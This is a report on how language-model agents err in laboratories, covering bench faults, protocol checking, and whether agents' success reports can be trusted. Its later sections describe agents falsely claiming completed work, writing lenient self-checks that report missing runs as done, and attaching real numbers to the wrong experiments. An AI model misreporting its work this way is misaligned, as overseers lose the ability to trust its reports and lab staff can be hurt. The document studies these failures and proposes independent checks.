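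Claude handled bubbles less well. A viscous protein solution foams easily, and the bubbles change the volume that the robot draws up, disrupt its level sensor and spoil the final optical reading. When Claude met an error caused by bubbles, it tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more bubbles. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that human experts had to intervene. According to the blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, they explained that the error code indicated a physical condition, and told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

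Anthropic says Claude mistook physical failures for software bugs. Retrying makes sense for many software faults. If a request fails because the network dropped, for example, a second request usually starts from the same state as the first. At the bench, the first attempt has already changed the sample. The error code was real, but Claude supplied the wrong cause and acted on it, and the damage grew with every retry.

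The foaming protein solution put nobody in danger. Retrying is riskier with a blocked needle or a reaction that has started to warm up, because a second attempt can add pressure or heat. Claude had trouble when the remedy depended on what the liquid was doing, but it handled two other kinds of fault in the same pilot, so the case doesn't show that it is generally poor at recovering from faults.

QuEra, a quantum computing company in the same programme, reported a comparable limit. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware because, as noze explains, it understood the equipment through its programs. It did write a script that restored a laser to its correct frequency in 695 of 700 tests, whereas the company's earlier hand-written script had worked about 58% of the time, so the alternative to an agent may also be quite unreliable.

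### Repeated commands and colliding arms

Software stops some errors before they have any physical effect. During a series of real measurements, Liu and colleagues' software refused or postponed 12 of 465 tool calls (2.6%). In three cases the agent repeated an identical call, which could have become an endless loop of resubmissions. In another three it tried to queue a well that was already in the queue, which would have counted twice against the experiment's budget. Once it requested an injection before a person had enabled it to run anything. Most of the others were conflicts over the use of the instrument or its queue. At one point the agent resubmitted a sample while the instrument was under direct control through the manufacturer's software.

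These requests look more like poor bookkeeping than confabulation, and none was obviously hazardous. They are useful because they give a rate, which is seldom available. They also indicate how much goes unrecorded elsewhere, because staff at a laboratory whose software doesn't log refusals would not know that their agent had tried to run the same sample twice.

Collisions are easier to see. *Words to World* (2026) tested how well recent models coordinate two robot arms that attach and detach LEGO blocks. GPT-6 failed mainly because the arms got in each other's way. Claude Opus 5 more often failed to coordinate the arms or did things in the wrong order. Both models are capable, so this kind of error has not disappeared with the coding failures of 2024. A dropped toy block is harmless, but in the automated biology laboratory that the paper describes, one arm pipettes while the other moves plates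 and tubes between instruments. A collision there could break an instrument or spill whatever the second arm was carrying, though giving each arm a fixed job may make collisions less likely.

### Injuries, fires and releases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a language-model agent causing an injury, fire or chemical release in a laboratory. *Safe-SDL* mentions some incidents without sources, but its descriptions are too vague to trace. The best-known controversy about an automated laboratory is over whether A-Lab in Berkeley made the new materials it reported.

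People already have serious laboratory accidents without AI. In 2011, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published a report on an explosion at Texas Tech University that badly injured a student. The student had made far more of an energetic compound than the laboratory's informal limit allowed. An agent can also get a quantity wrong, and the laboratory had no enforced limit to prevent this. By the time of the report, the agency had gathered information on 120 accidents in university laboratories since 2001, with 96 injuries and three deaths.

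Ordinary robots also kill people occasionally. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots that struck someone while moving under their own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. The maintenance deaths are relevant to agents that leave work jammed or half-finished, because somebody then has to reach into the machine. Laboratory robots are usually smaller and weaker than factory robots, so the circumstances of these deaths are a better guide to the risk from a liquid handler than the number of them.

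Neither set of figures can be turned into an accident rate to compare with agents. The Chemical Safety Board's 120 accidents are only those it learned about, and nobody knows how many hours of laboratory work they came from. LabSafety Bench, a test of what language models know about laboratory safety, quotes other figures from the same agency, but these count accidental chemical releases in general, not laboratory accidents specifically. For agents, there is no reliable count of accidents and no public total of the hours they have spent controlling equipment.

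An absence of accident reports offers little reassurance, because agents have not yet done much hazardous work under close observation. The published work is mostly small and deliberately harmless. Mandal and colleagues report no damage in 1,200 attempts by four models. Even if the attempts were independent and no damage went unnoticed, the true rate of damage could be as high as one in 400, at 95% confidence. Their instrument, an atomic force microscope, also contains very little that could burn or poison anyone, so the result provides almost no evidence about an agent that handles flammable solvents.

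Minor accidents may not become public. US employers must tell the federal workplace regulator about a work-related death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye. The rule does not cover a cracked vessel, a small spill or a burn that needs only first aid. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, relies largely on news stories, and journalists seldom hear about a flooded liquid handler. Laboratories also have reasons to stay quiet, such as embarrassment and commercial secrecy.

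Even when an accident is reported, the report may not mention the agent. If a robot arm hits a technician, the report will probably describe the arm, the guard and the injury. To trace the accident to a language model, an investigator would need to know which program sent the command, what information the agent had been given and what it assumed about the state of the machine. If the laboratory keeps only the robot's own log, the investigator can confirm that the arm moved but cannot tell whether an agent made up the reason for moving it.

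Some failures may go unseen because nobody is at the bench. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) points out that communication faults add to the uncertainty. If a command times out, the controlling software may be unable to determine whether the instrument carried out all, some or none of it. A leak that follows could easily be recorded as a connection error.

Published success stories can also leave out the human help involved. In another of Anthropic's partner pilots, run by the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Anthropic's announcement described an agent that found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan's own report added that the system had messaged a human operator, who carried the sample to the centrifuge and back. Both accounts are accurate, but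 a safety officer who read only Anthropic's would not learn that the recovery had put a person next to the equipment. The essay proposes that developers publish all their trials, including the ones they excluded, with the types of failure and the amount of human help each needed.

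## Whether agents can find and correct their own wrong procedures and quantities

Many of an agent's mistakes at the bench are already in the protocol it writes. If it rereads the protocol and corrects a wrong volume, no equipment acts on the error and nobody has to step in. Agents catch a good share of their errors this way, but they are much less reliable at catching errors that are consistent with the rest of the protocol.

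### How a protocol goes wrong in the writing

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defects of written biology protocols into four kinds. A value or reagent can be wrong, such as an incubation at 4 °C that should be at 37 °C. A step can be missing, as when a protocol washes labelled cells without first stopping the labelling reaction. Two distant steps can be inconsistent, as when a protocol prepares one number of samples and later uses reagents for another. An instruction can also be too vague to follow, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer". Li and colleagues screen for these defects before they generate any robot code, because otherwise the code may run without errors and carry out an invalid experiment.

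A mistake about a substance's identity can be harder to see. Chemistry software often writes a molecule as a line of text, and a small slip can turn that text into a valid description of a different molecule. *RxnMiner* (2026), a study of how well models read reactions from published figures, includes a case in which Claude Opus 5 left a chlorine atom out of both a starting material and its product, and the omission spread to all three entries in the table. A check of the notation alone could have passed them, and the reaction still looked consistent because the same atom was missing on both sides. In *From Answers to States* (2026), Qwen3.5-Plus accidentally reused a label that marks where a ring closes while editing a molecule. Its answer gave the product seven rings, but a ring-counting program found nine. Both cases are illustrations, so they don't indicate how often such errors happen.

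Protocols can also include steps that the available machines can't perform. Li and colleagues' system breaks a protocol into 26 kinds of standard action. For example, it turns an instruction to add blue dye to every occupied well into 17 separate transfers. It compares these actions with the abilities of 45 devices and leaves any step that no device can perform to a person. Without a list of what each device can do, an agent has to rely on its own idea of the equipment's abilities, as Coscientist did when it called a function that didn't exist.

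### AutoLabs and its self-checks

AutoLabs, PNNL's system for turning a scientist's request into instructions for a liquid handler, has probably had the most detailed public test of self-correction. A supervisor agent talks to the user and passes work to five other agents. One clarifies the request, one calculates quantities, one assigns chemicals to vials, one adds the heating, stirring and waiting, and one puts the steps into the required format. Rule-based code then writes the robot's file. Panapitiya and colleagues found this more reliable than asking a model to write it.

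The calculation tools still get chemicals' densities and molecular weights from a language model. If the model gives a wrong density, the tool will do the arithmetic correctly but return a wrong volume.

A self-check agent reviews the finished steps in one of two ways. In a guided check, it checks for seven common sources of error one at a time, including units, delays, plate layout and transfers between plates. In an unguided check, it receives the system's instructions, the whole conversation and the finished steps, and looks for any mistake. It can revise the steps up to five times and stops when it finds no more errors.

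Panapitiya and colleagues wrote correct procedures by hand for five tasks. The easiest was preparing a set of eight calibration samples. The others were a set of electrolyte solutions, a synthesis on one plate, a synthesis with samples transferred to a second plate, and a similar synthesis stopped at six different times. They ran each of 20 versions of AutoLabs ten times and compared the procedures it wrote with their own. The scores therefore measure what the agent told the robot to do, not what ended up in the vials.

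To measure the error in quantities, they took each chemical in each vial and compared the agent's amount, *a*, with the correct amount, *r*:

nRMSE = √(mean of (a − r)²) / (largest r − smallest r)

A single agent using GPT-4o scored 0.25 on the two-plate synthesis, which means a typical error of 250 microlitres if the correct amounts run from 0 to 1,000 microlitres. With o3-mini, a model trained to reason through problems in steps, the score fell to 0.10. The best version overall used o3-mini for all its agents, along with tools and guided checks, and averaged 0.03.

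Panapitiya and colleagues report their results as reductions in error. Turned around, their figures show what happens when a part is taken away:

| Part removed | Error in quantities afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reasoning model, single agent | About 4 times as large |
| Reasoning model, several agents | About 6 times as large |
| Unguided check, single agent using GPT-4o | About 1.6 times as large |
| Unguided check, other versions | More than twice as large |

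The electrolyte task shows what the reasoning model contributed. The request listed one additive as a 1% solution, but GPT-4o treated it as pure. A vial prepared this way would contain about a hundredth of the intended amount of the additive. GPT-4o often had the right steps in the right order but got the numbers wrong, so a reviewer who only skimmed its protocols would have found them convincing.

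Guided checks improved the steps more than unguided checks did, and the quantities less. But o3-mini performed every unguided check, even when GPT-4o had written the protocol. Panapitiya and colleagues accept that having a stronger model correct a weaker one was probably decisive in those cases. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, warn more generally that a result should be attributed to the whole system unless the parts have been tested separately. The protocols that o3-mini wrote itself are better evidence for self-correction, because the unguided check apparently cut the error by more than half there too.

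An average of 0.03 is good, but it can include a dangerous outlier. Every amount could be slightly off, or 99 in a hundred could be perfect and the last wrong by 30% of the whole range. The difference hardly matters for a calibration curve, but it could matter a great deal for a reactive ingredient.

Adding tools and people did not always help. In one synthesis, the agent entered "ammonia" into a calculator when the bottle held a solution of ammonia in water, and the calculator returned the wrong concentration. The versions that used o3-mini throughout spread additions of water over several steps against explicit instructions, which was inefficient but not chemically wrong. When three users with little chemistry knowledge answered the agent's questions, the procedures for the simple and moderately difficult tasks were less accurate than when the agent used its own judgement.

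An expert on the robot improved most results but missed some errors in stirring and capping while concentrating on the chemicals. In the timed synthesis, AutoLabs never told the robot to cool the plate after the reaction. The request hadn't mentioned cooling, though a chemist would probably have assumed it was needed. This kind of omission barely changes a score, but someone who picks up the hot plate could get burned.

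GPT-4o and o3-mini are now old models, and newer ones would probably make far fewer calculation errors. The study is still useful because its design separates the writer, the checker and the tools, which few later papers do.

### Newer measurements of protocol accuracy

*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test of how well models find errors in protocols someone else wrote. The test used 2,649 short biology protocols, of which 1,304 contained at least one error. Shao and colleagues introduced the errors with a language model's help, by changing an action, a material or a value, or by breaking a condition that a later step depended on. Each model saw the request and the protocol, but no correct version. The team trained a verifier, also called BioPRM, on more than 22,000 similar examples.

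| Model | Flawed protocols caught | Sound protocols wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 9.5% |
| BioPRM | 79.6% | 9.4% |

False alarms matter as much as detected errors. About half of the test protocols were flawed, but a working laboratory would hope for far fewer. If 50 in 1,000 were flawed, GPT-6-luna would catch about 38 of them at these rates and also flag about 406 sound protocols, or nearly 11 false alarms for each real error it caught. People would soon stop reading the warnings, and an agent that acts on its own warnings may change a protocol that was already correct. BioPRM would raise about two false alarms for each real error it caught, which is much more manageable.

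BioPRM did worst on broken conditions, where a step needs something that an earlier step never set up or has already used. It found and correctly labelled only 49% of these errors, which include some of those most likely to hurt someone, such as opening a vessel that hasn't been cooled. Each step looks normal on its own, so the reviewer has to keep track of the state of the experiment.

BioPRM had an advantage because it was trained on errors made the same way as those in the test. The protocols had at most seven steps, and Shao and colleagues leave longer procedures and naturally occurring errors for later work. The general-purpose models in the table are not their developers' strongest, so the best current agents may do better.

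Errors that people actually make are harder to collect than planted ones. Li and colleagues combined 2,000 protocols containing planted defects, 500 for each of four kinds, with a set of protocols containing mistakes made by student teams in the iGEM synthetic biology competition. Their system proposes a repair, checks it against the original for other changes, and tries again if it finds any. After 12 unsuccessful revisions, it marks the protocol as unresolved. If the evidence doesn't show what an instruction meant, the system leaves the question for a person instead of guessing. Li and colleagues report that it corrected errors better than leading general-purpose models. It had learned partly by comparing earlier repairs with verified protocols that it did not write.

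Adapting a sound protocol to a new experiment is a more routine task. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built 149 questions from changes that scientists had made to published protocols. They work at Benchling, a life-sciences software company whose platform recorded the changes. A good answer had to handle both the change and its effects on later steps. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested, graded the answers. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult questions, did not test human experts and did not let the models ask for clarification, so the scores don't measure how often the models would fail at routine changes.

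They also gave each model ten attempts at every question and counted only the best. Claude Opus 5 still missed about a quarter of the credit. The grader picked the best attempt using the marking scheme, which an agent in a laboratory won't have. If an agent could review its own ten drafts perfectly and always choose the best, its score would rise from its average to its best.

Human reviewers find such problems hard too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test based on 52 unpublished protocols, in which the models had to explain why an experiment had failed. Twelve biologists with doctorates also took the test, and the 80th-percentile score among them was only 36.4%. All the models tested in August 2025 scored lower. The result is too old to rank today's models against people, but it suggests that not every biologist who reads a protocol will see what is wrong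 with it.

### Procedures that worked at the first attempt

Some agents have written procedures that worked on real equipment straight away. In August 2026, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues at Google reported that an extended version of Co-Scientist, a multi-agent system built on Gemini, adapted growth recipes to the limits of a home-built furnace within minutes. All three semiconductors they tried (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide) grew as single-layer films at the first attempt.

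The three films the agent grew in a row are good evidence that models can do more than produce plausible text. A recipe for one furnace often fails in another because the gas flow and heating differ, so an agent that had confabulated the important settings would have been unlikely to succeed three times. Measured results are also stronger evidence than scores from another language model, because there is a clear answer to whether a film grew.

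After three successes, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, even if the attempts were independent. These films are also among the most studied materials of their type, so the model had many published recipes to draw on. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, people led the materials work, while Co-Scientist worked alone on the computer science problems in the same paper. A person who knows the furnace may well notice an impossible setting before the run starts.

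Co-Scientist needed much more help with a harder task in the same project, which was to find a safer way to make a layered material that normally requires a toxic etching step. TechFeed reports that Co-Scientist needed 25 rounds of human feedback to reach a structure close to the target, and that the arrangement of the atoms remains unconfirmed. The two results suggest that agents adapt known procedures well but need outside correction to devise new ones.

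*Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that reliably ran electrical measurements on very thin devices over many days. The agent worked from procedures that had already been validated in experiments, and experts had to work with it to develop new procedures from existing data for each new type of device. Much of its reliability therefore comes from what the experts had checked beforehand.

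### How one error becomes the premise of later steps

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026, BioPharma Dive) describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and carried on. Mukherjee is concerned that when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision, it can affect which tools the agent calls and which evidence it uses.

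Suppose an agent wrongly records that a molecule does not damage the liver. It then has no reason to order a test on liver cells or look for a safer alternative. It might compare the molecule's other properties correctly and recommend it for the next round. Someone who checked only the comparison would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in a fact recorded before the comparison began.

Likewise, if the agent gets the concentration of a stock solution wrong, every dilution on the plate will be wrong by the same factor. The dilutions will still be consistent with each other, so the results may form a smooth curve. Random errors are easier to notice because they produce scatter, which alerted GPT-5 and Ginkgo's staff to the unreliable early plates.

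An error in an agent's intermediate work doesn't always carry through to its final answer. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports an experiment on chemistry models that sometimes draft part of a molecule before they answer. When researchers corrupted drafts that did not already contain the full answer, the final answer changed in 11.5% of cases for a model called Chem-R and 34.6% for a variant, Chem-R-Faithful. Most answers stayed the same, perhaps because the models could still go back to the original question. A laboratory agent can also return to the original request, but by then it may have added the wrong liquid, which it can't undo by rereading the request.

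### When the reviewer shares the mistake

Self-correction works best on slips, which contradict something already in the model's context. If the user asks for 12 samples and the protocol makes 10, the model can find the error by comparing the two. It can find a unit mismatch or a missing plate number in the same way. False beliefs, such as a wrongly recalled density, are harder to correct because nothing in the context contradicts them.

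A simple formula shows why more rounds of review may not help. Let *f* be the share of errors that come from a false belief the reviewer shares, and assume that it never catches these. If each review catches a slip with probability *s*, the share of errors left after *k* reviews is

f + (1 − f)(1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose *f* is 30% and *s* is 50%. One review leaves 65% of the errors and five leave about 32%, but more reviews can't reduce the share below 30%. An agent that stops when it finds nothing more to correct, as AutoLabs does, will leave that 30% in place and report that the protocol has no errors.

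The value of *f* is unknown for laboratory agents. The tests by Shao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues don't measure it, because they use errors that someone else introduced. These tests may also overstate how well models review their own work, since a planted error often conflicts with what the model would have written and is therefore easier for it to notice than its own error. A direct test would give each model its own uncorrected protocols and an equal number written by a different model, with errors of similar difficulty, and compare how many errors it caught in each set. AutoLabs comes closest to this test when it has o3-mini review its own work. The large fall in error suggests that many of the model's mistakes were slips, but the study doesn't establish why the rest remained.

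A second model can help if it has information the first lacks, as o3-mini did when it checked GPT-4o. But two models may lack the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a supplier's data sheet. In a smaller experiment, Panapitiya and colleagues gave AutoLabs three similar procedures from earlier work, and its accuracy in choosing steps rose by 4% to 12% on the four harder tasks. Rereading the original instructions could not have supplied some of the missing details, such as the permitted shaking speeds.

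Results from the equipment can expose a false belief too, provided the agent interprets them correctly. In the Genentech pilot, Claude received a real error code and still kept stirring the foaming well. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a stricter check for coatings made of many thin layers. Before running any recipe written by the agent, the researchers required the thickness of the repeating layers to be within 3% of the result from a human-written recipe. They withheld that recipe from the agent and verified the outcome with X-rays, so the agent did not judge whether its own recipe had worked.

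Such a test comes after the run, which is acceptable for a mirror coating but too late for a mixture that might overheat. In hazardous work, a source outside the model is most needed for numbers whose errors would not show up elsewhere in the protocol, such as the concentration of a stock solution or the density of a liquid, which AutoLabs took from a language model.

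## Whether an agent's report of success can be trusted

An agent can write a sound protocol and still misreport what happened when the robot ran it. Suppose an agent records that the robot has emptied a waste bottle when it hasn't. Software that checks the next command against the recorded state will treat the bottle as empty and let the robot pour into it. The bottle then overflows, even though the command was correct and passed its check. A technician who trusts the log can be misled in the same way.

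### Not done, failed or misread

A success report can be false because the step never happened, because it failed, or because a person or system misread the result. The distinction matters because each case leaves the laboratory in a different state.

| What happened | State of the laboratory | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never did the step | The reagent is still in its bottle | Later steps act on a vessel that lacks it |
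| The robot did the step, but it failed | Some of the reagent has moved, perhaps to the wrong place | A repeat may add a second dose |
| The step ran, but the result was misread | The vessel holds something other than what the report names | People store or handle it as the wrong substance |

A log of the commands sent to the equipment can reveal a step that never started. Finding a step that started but failed usually takes a sensor. In Coscientist's caffeine analysis, for example, the code ran but an air bubble entered the instrument. Finding a misread result, such as Claude Opus 5's report of a good image from a bent microscope tip, takes a second measurement or a comparison with a known sample.

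### Papers about work that never happened

Most of the evidence on false reports comes from research done entirely on computers, where nearly every action leaves a file to inspect. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 open research problems each. Ten scientists supplied the problems, which were unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and set the conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its data and code, ran its own computations and wrote a new paper. It had no time limit and could return to its work up to five times. It received the rules in advance, including that every number in its paper had to trace to a log entry.

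None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, some for more than one reason. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers reported work the agent had not done. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as if the program had computed them.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Papers with false claims of completed work, out of 15 |
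|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 9 to 12 |

The gap between the top three agents and the rest is the most encouraging part of the result, since it suggests that false claims of completed work are not inherent to language models. The headline figure is also strict, because a paper fails if it misses a single criterion. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity criteria but still had four papers rejected. Similarly, if a laboratory agent's report on each step is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 64% of its 50-step runs will contain at least one false report.

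One of the false claims shows how an agent's own check can mislead it. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished, using the launcher's list of runs instead of the original plan. The check reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent trusted this result in its later reviews.

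In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 had to run each method ten times with different random starting points. It reported that the logs were complete with ten runs for every method, although its own count had listed only one for a simple baseline. The missing runs didn't affect the results because the baseline gave the same answer every time. In a laboratory, an agent that reported one measurement as ten would hide all the variation between samples.

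Lee and colleagues read the working records behind 64 of the papers and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58. In 34, the agent recognised it had missed a requirement but noted this or continued with a weaker solution instead of fixing it. They count this as a weakness, which is fair for research, but for safety an agent that admits it didn't finish is much better than one that reports success, because the next person at least knows what is missing.

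### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined the same papers and found that agents misattributed numbers more often than they invented them. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. After they excluded items that weren't results, 211 remained, of which 53 lacked proper support. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. They found no source in the files for the other six. This doesn't prove that the agent made them up, because it may have calculated some of them while writing and never saved them.

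The misplaced numbers could look convincing. One paper listed a score of 0.9992 for the new method, but that was the baseline's score. Another listed 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of operations, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds one step took. Some papers also described the agent's work almost correctly, for example reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320.

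A similar error at the bench could attach a real temperature to the wrong vessel. For example, the log might give 22 °C for a flask that is still hot because the agent copied the reading from the flask next to it. The danger to the person who picks up the hot flask is much the same as if the agent had invented the number, but the difference matters when designing a check, because a search for "22" in the instrument files would find the copied reading and miss the error.

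The figure of 114 failures depends partly on the judge. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade a sample of 30 papers with the same criteria, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The exact failure rate is therefore much less certain than the existence of the problem. Both judges put OpenAI's agents well ahead, so bias towards the judge's own developer is unlikely to explain the whole ranking.

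There is also some evidence of agents reporting their results accurately. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read the code and the raw records of the model's output behind two papers written by agents and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to show how often agents report accurately, but they show that an agent can report its own failures over a long project.

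None of these agents controlled a robot, so the percentages don't carry over to laboratories. A research paper makes far more claims than a report that a robot has moved a plate, and laboratory equipment often keeps records that the agent didn't write. But errors can arise in the same ways in a laboratory, where an agent can also check its work against its own incomplete list or attach a real reading to the wrong sample. The computer studies were easier than laboratory work in one respect, because the agents could reread their files and repeat a missing run without using up material. An agent in a laboratory may have no record of a droplet that missed its well.

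### Claims of completion in 97 tasks

*Into the Unknown* set problems that nobody had solved, and agents may be more reliable when the work is well defined. In *FrontierChallenge*, Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 97 well-defined tasks, including analyses of chemical, biological and materials data. They work at Apodex, which makes one of the models. The agents worked with supplied files and did not operate equipment. In one task, they received a photograph of a plate used to follow a chemical reaction, on which the starting material and the product appear as separate spots. They had to measure the spots, work out how far the reaction had gone, recommend when to stop it, and submit the analysis code, several tables, an annotated image and a report.

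The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, each fully completed 20 of the 97 tasks. Average scores were much higher, up to 87.9 out of 100, because most submissions were nearly complete. In analytical chemistry, the highest average score was 87.6, but only one model fully completed any task, and its pass rate was 4%.

Su and colleagues then looked at how the agents described their own work. They searched the final messages of 970 runs for language that claimed completion. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) contained such language. So did 90.1% of the runs that passed, which gives roughly these totals:

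| | Claimed completion | Did not claim completion |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 109 | 12 |
| Failed | 641 | 208 |

Overall, 12.5% of runs passed. Among runs that the agent claimed to have completed, about 14.5% passed, so the claim adds almost no information. The absence of a claim is somewhat more useful, since only about 5.5% of those runs passed.

Some of the 641 claims were not false in a way that would matter in a laboratory. A run had to score at least 99.9 to pass, so one missing figure label could make it fail. The search also looked only for certain wording, so it could count an agent that said it had completed the report but admitted that part of the analysis was missing. The runs that scored below 50 are better evidence because they left out much of the work. Agents claimed completion less often in these runs than in higher-scoring ones, but still did so in 61.2% of them.

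Error messages were no better a guide to whether a run had succeeded. Agents encountered at least one tool error in 94.2% of the runs that passed and 80.7% of those that failed, probably because the successful agents recovered from their errors. A laboratory manager who checked the logs for errors would learn little about which experiments had worked.

Su and colleagues also had language models grade how the agents worked, separately from the results. Every agent scored highest, or nearly so, for staying faithful to the output of the programs it had run, and lowest for recognising the limits of its work and the ways it might have failed. These scores fit the finding by Alfaqeeh and colleagues that most unsupported numbers were real ones.

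### A-Lab and its 41 new materials

The best-known false successes in an automated laboratory came from A-Lab, which is not a language-model agent. A-Lab uses robots to make inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation. Models trained on published research proposed the first recipes. A-Lab's software then interpreted the results and used them to choose better recipes when an attempt failed.

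A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to find out what a powder contained. X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. The software compared the measured pattern with the pattern expected from the target compound. This works well if the possible compounds have clearly different patterns, but some are hard to tell apart. For example, an ordered crystal, in which each element has its own positions, can have a very similar pattern to a disordered crystal of the same elements, in which two elements share the same positions more or less at random.

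Critics led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London went through A-Lab's diffraction data compound by compound. They argued in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the A-Lab team had neglected disorder. In their view, many of the supposedly new, ordered compounds were more likely to be known disordered materials. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

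*Author Correction: An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, published in January 2026, reduced the reported successes from 41 of 58 targets (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%). The team removed one compound from both counts because it had been in the training data by mistake. A manual reanalysis supported the platform's conclusion for 36 of the remaining 40 successes, and the team removed the other four because diffraction alone could not settle them. The correction also explained that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

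The drop from 41 to 36 is modest, and the reanalysis supports A-Lab's claim to have made most of its targets. The change in what "novel" meant is the larger concession, because the paper had become famous for the discovery of new materials. The critics' objection was also broader than the correction, since they doubted the identity of many compounds that remain in the count.

The fault lay in the automated reading of the diffraction patterns and in the claims people based on it. No language model wrote a false report. The case still matters for laboratories with agents, because even an honest agent will probably repeat a "target made" result from such software. The robots had mixed and heated the powders, so a log of their movements would have shown no error. In a laboratory that uses each result to plan the next experiment, a false success also ends the search for a working recipe. If the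 powder then goes to another laboratory under the wrong name, the people there will look up the hazards of the wrong material.

### Evidence that does not depend on the agent

A-Lab's critics could challenge its result because they had the measured patterns as well as the conclusions. Raw instrument files let another person or program repeat the interpretation. They are most useful for catching misread results, and they need to record which sample, instrument and run each reading came from.

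Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that shows why this labelling matters. It takes a number from a paper and finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each entry:

score = words in common / √(words in the paper's context × words in either context)

The program repeats this for up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the last digits slightly changed. It certifies a number only if the number's best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. The decoys are needed because a large set of files contains so many numbers that a wrong one will often match something by coincidence.

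When a check only looked for each number somewhere in the files, it accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that lacked proper support. The program accepted seven of these 53 numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5, given the labelling guide and the best-matching entries, accepted 19. Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 were right. But it certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the others were also right, so it would be wrong to treat every uncertified number as false. A laboratory could use such a program to clear some claims automatically and send the rest to a person.

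A correctly traced number can still support a false conclusion. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists unsuitable benchmarks and data leakage (when information reserved for testing reaches the system before the test) among the potential failures of automated research systems. A laboratory example is the case in *Safe-SDL* where the instrument couldn't distinguish a by-product from the product.

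Independent sensors can detect steps that failed or never happened. If a robot dispenses 5 millilitres of water into a vessel on a balance, the reading should rise by about 5 grams. If the reading doesn't change, the water went somewhere else or never left the bottle, even if the agent reports success. The sensor has to measure the result. A count of motor steps would not be enough because it only repeats the command, as the jammed microscope at Boston College showed.

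No published study appears to measure how many false reports such sensors catch. The best evidence comes from individual cases, such as the Toronto agent built by Liu and colleagues, which correctly flagged failed sample transfers. Sensors can also fail, and one that shares a power supply or a calibration error with the equipment it monitors may fail at the same time. For a hazardous step, a laboratory would want two sensors that work on different principles, such as a balance and a camera.

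Control samples test whether a measurement means what it seems to mean. A blank contains everything except the substance of interest, so it should give no signal. If it does give one, a signal from the real sample proves little. A positive control contains a known amount of the substance and should give a known signal. An automated system called VERID used controls to expose a false hit. Controls might also have helped A-Lab's team, who could have put known disordered materials through the same automated analysis to see how often the software mistook them for ordered ones.

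A control can reveal faults only in the steps it goes through. If a technician pipettes the positive control by hand and the robot pipettes the samples, the control will give the expected result even when the robot's tip is blocked. The agent also shouldn't be able to decide after the run that a failed control doesn't count.

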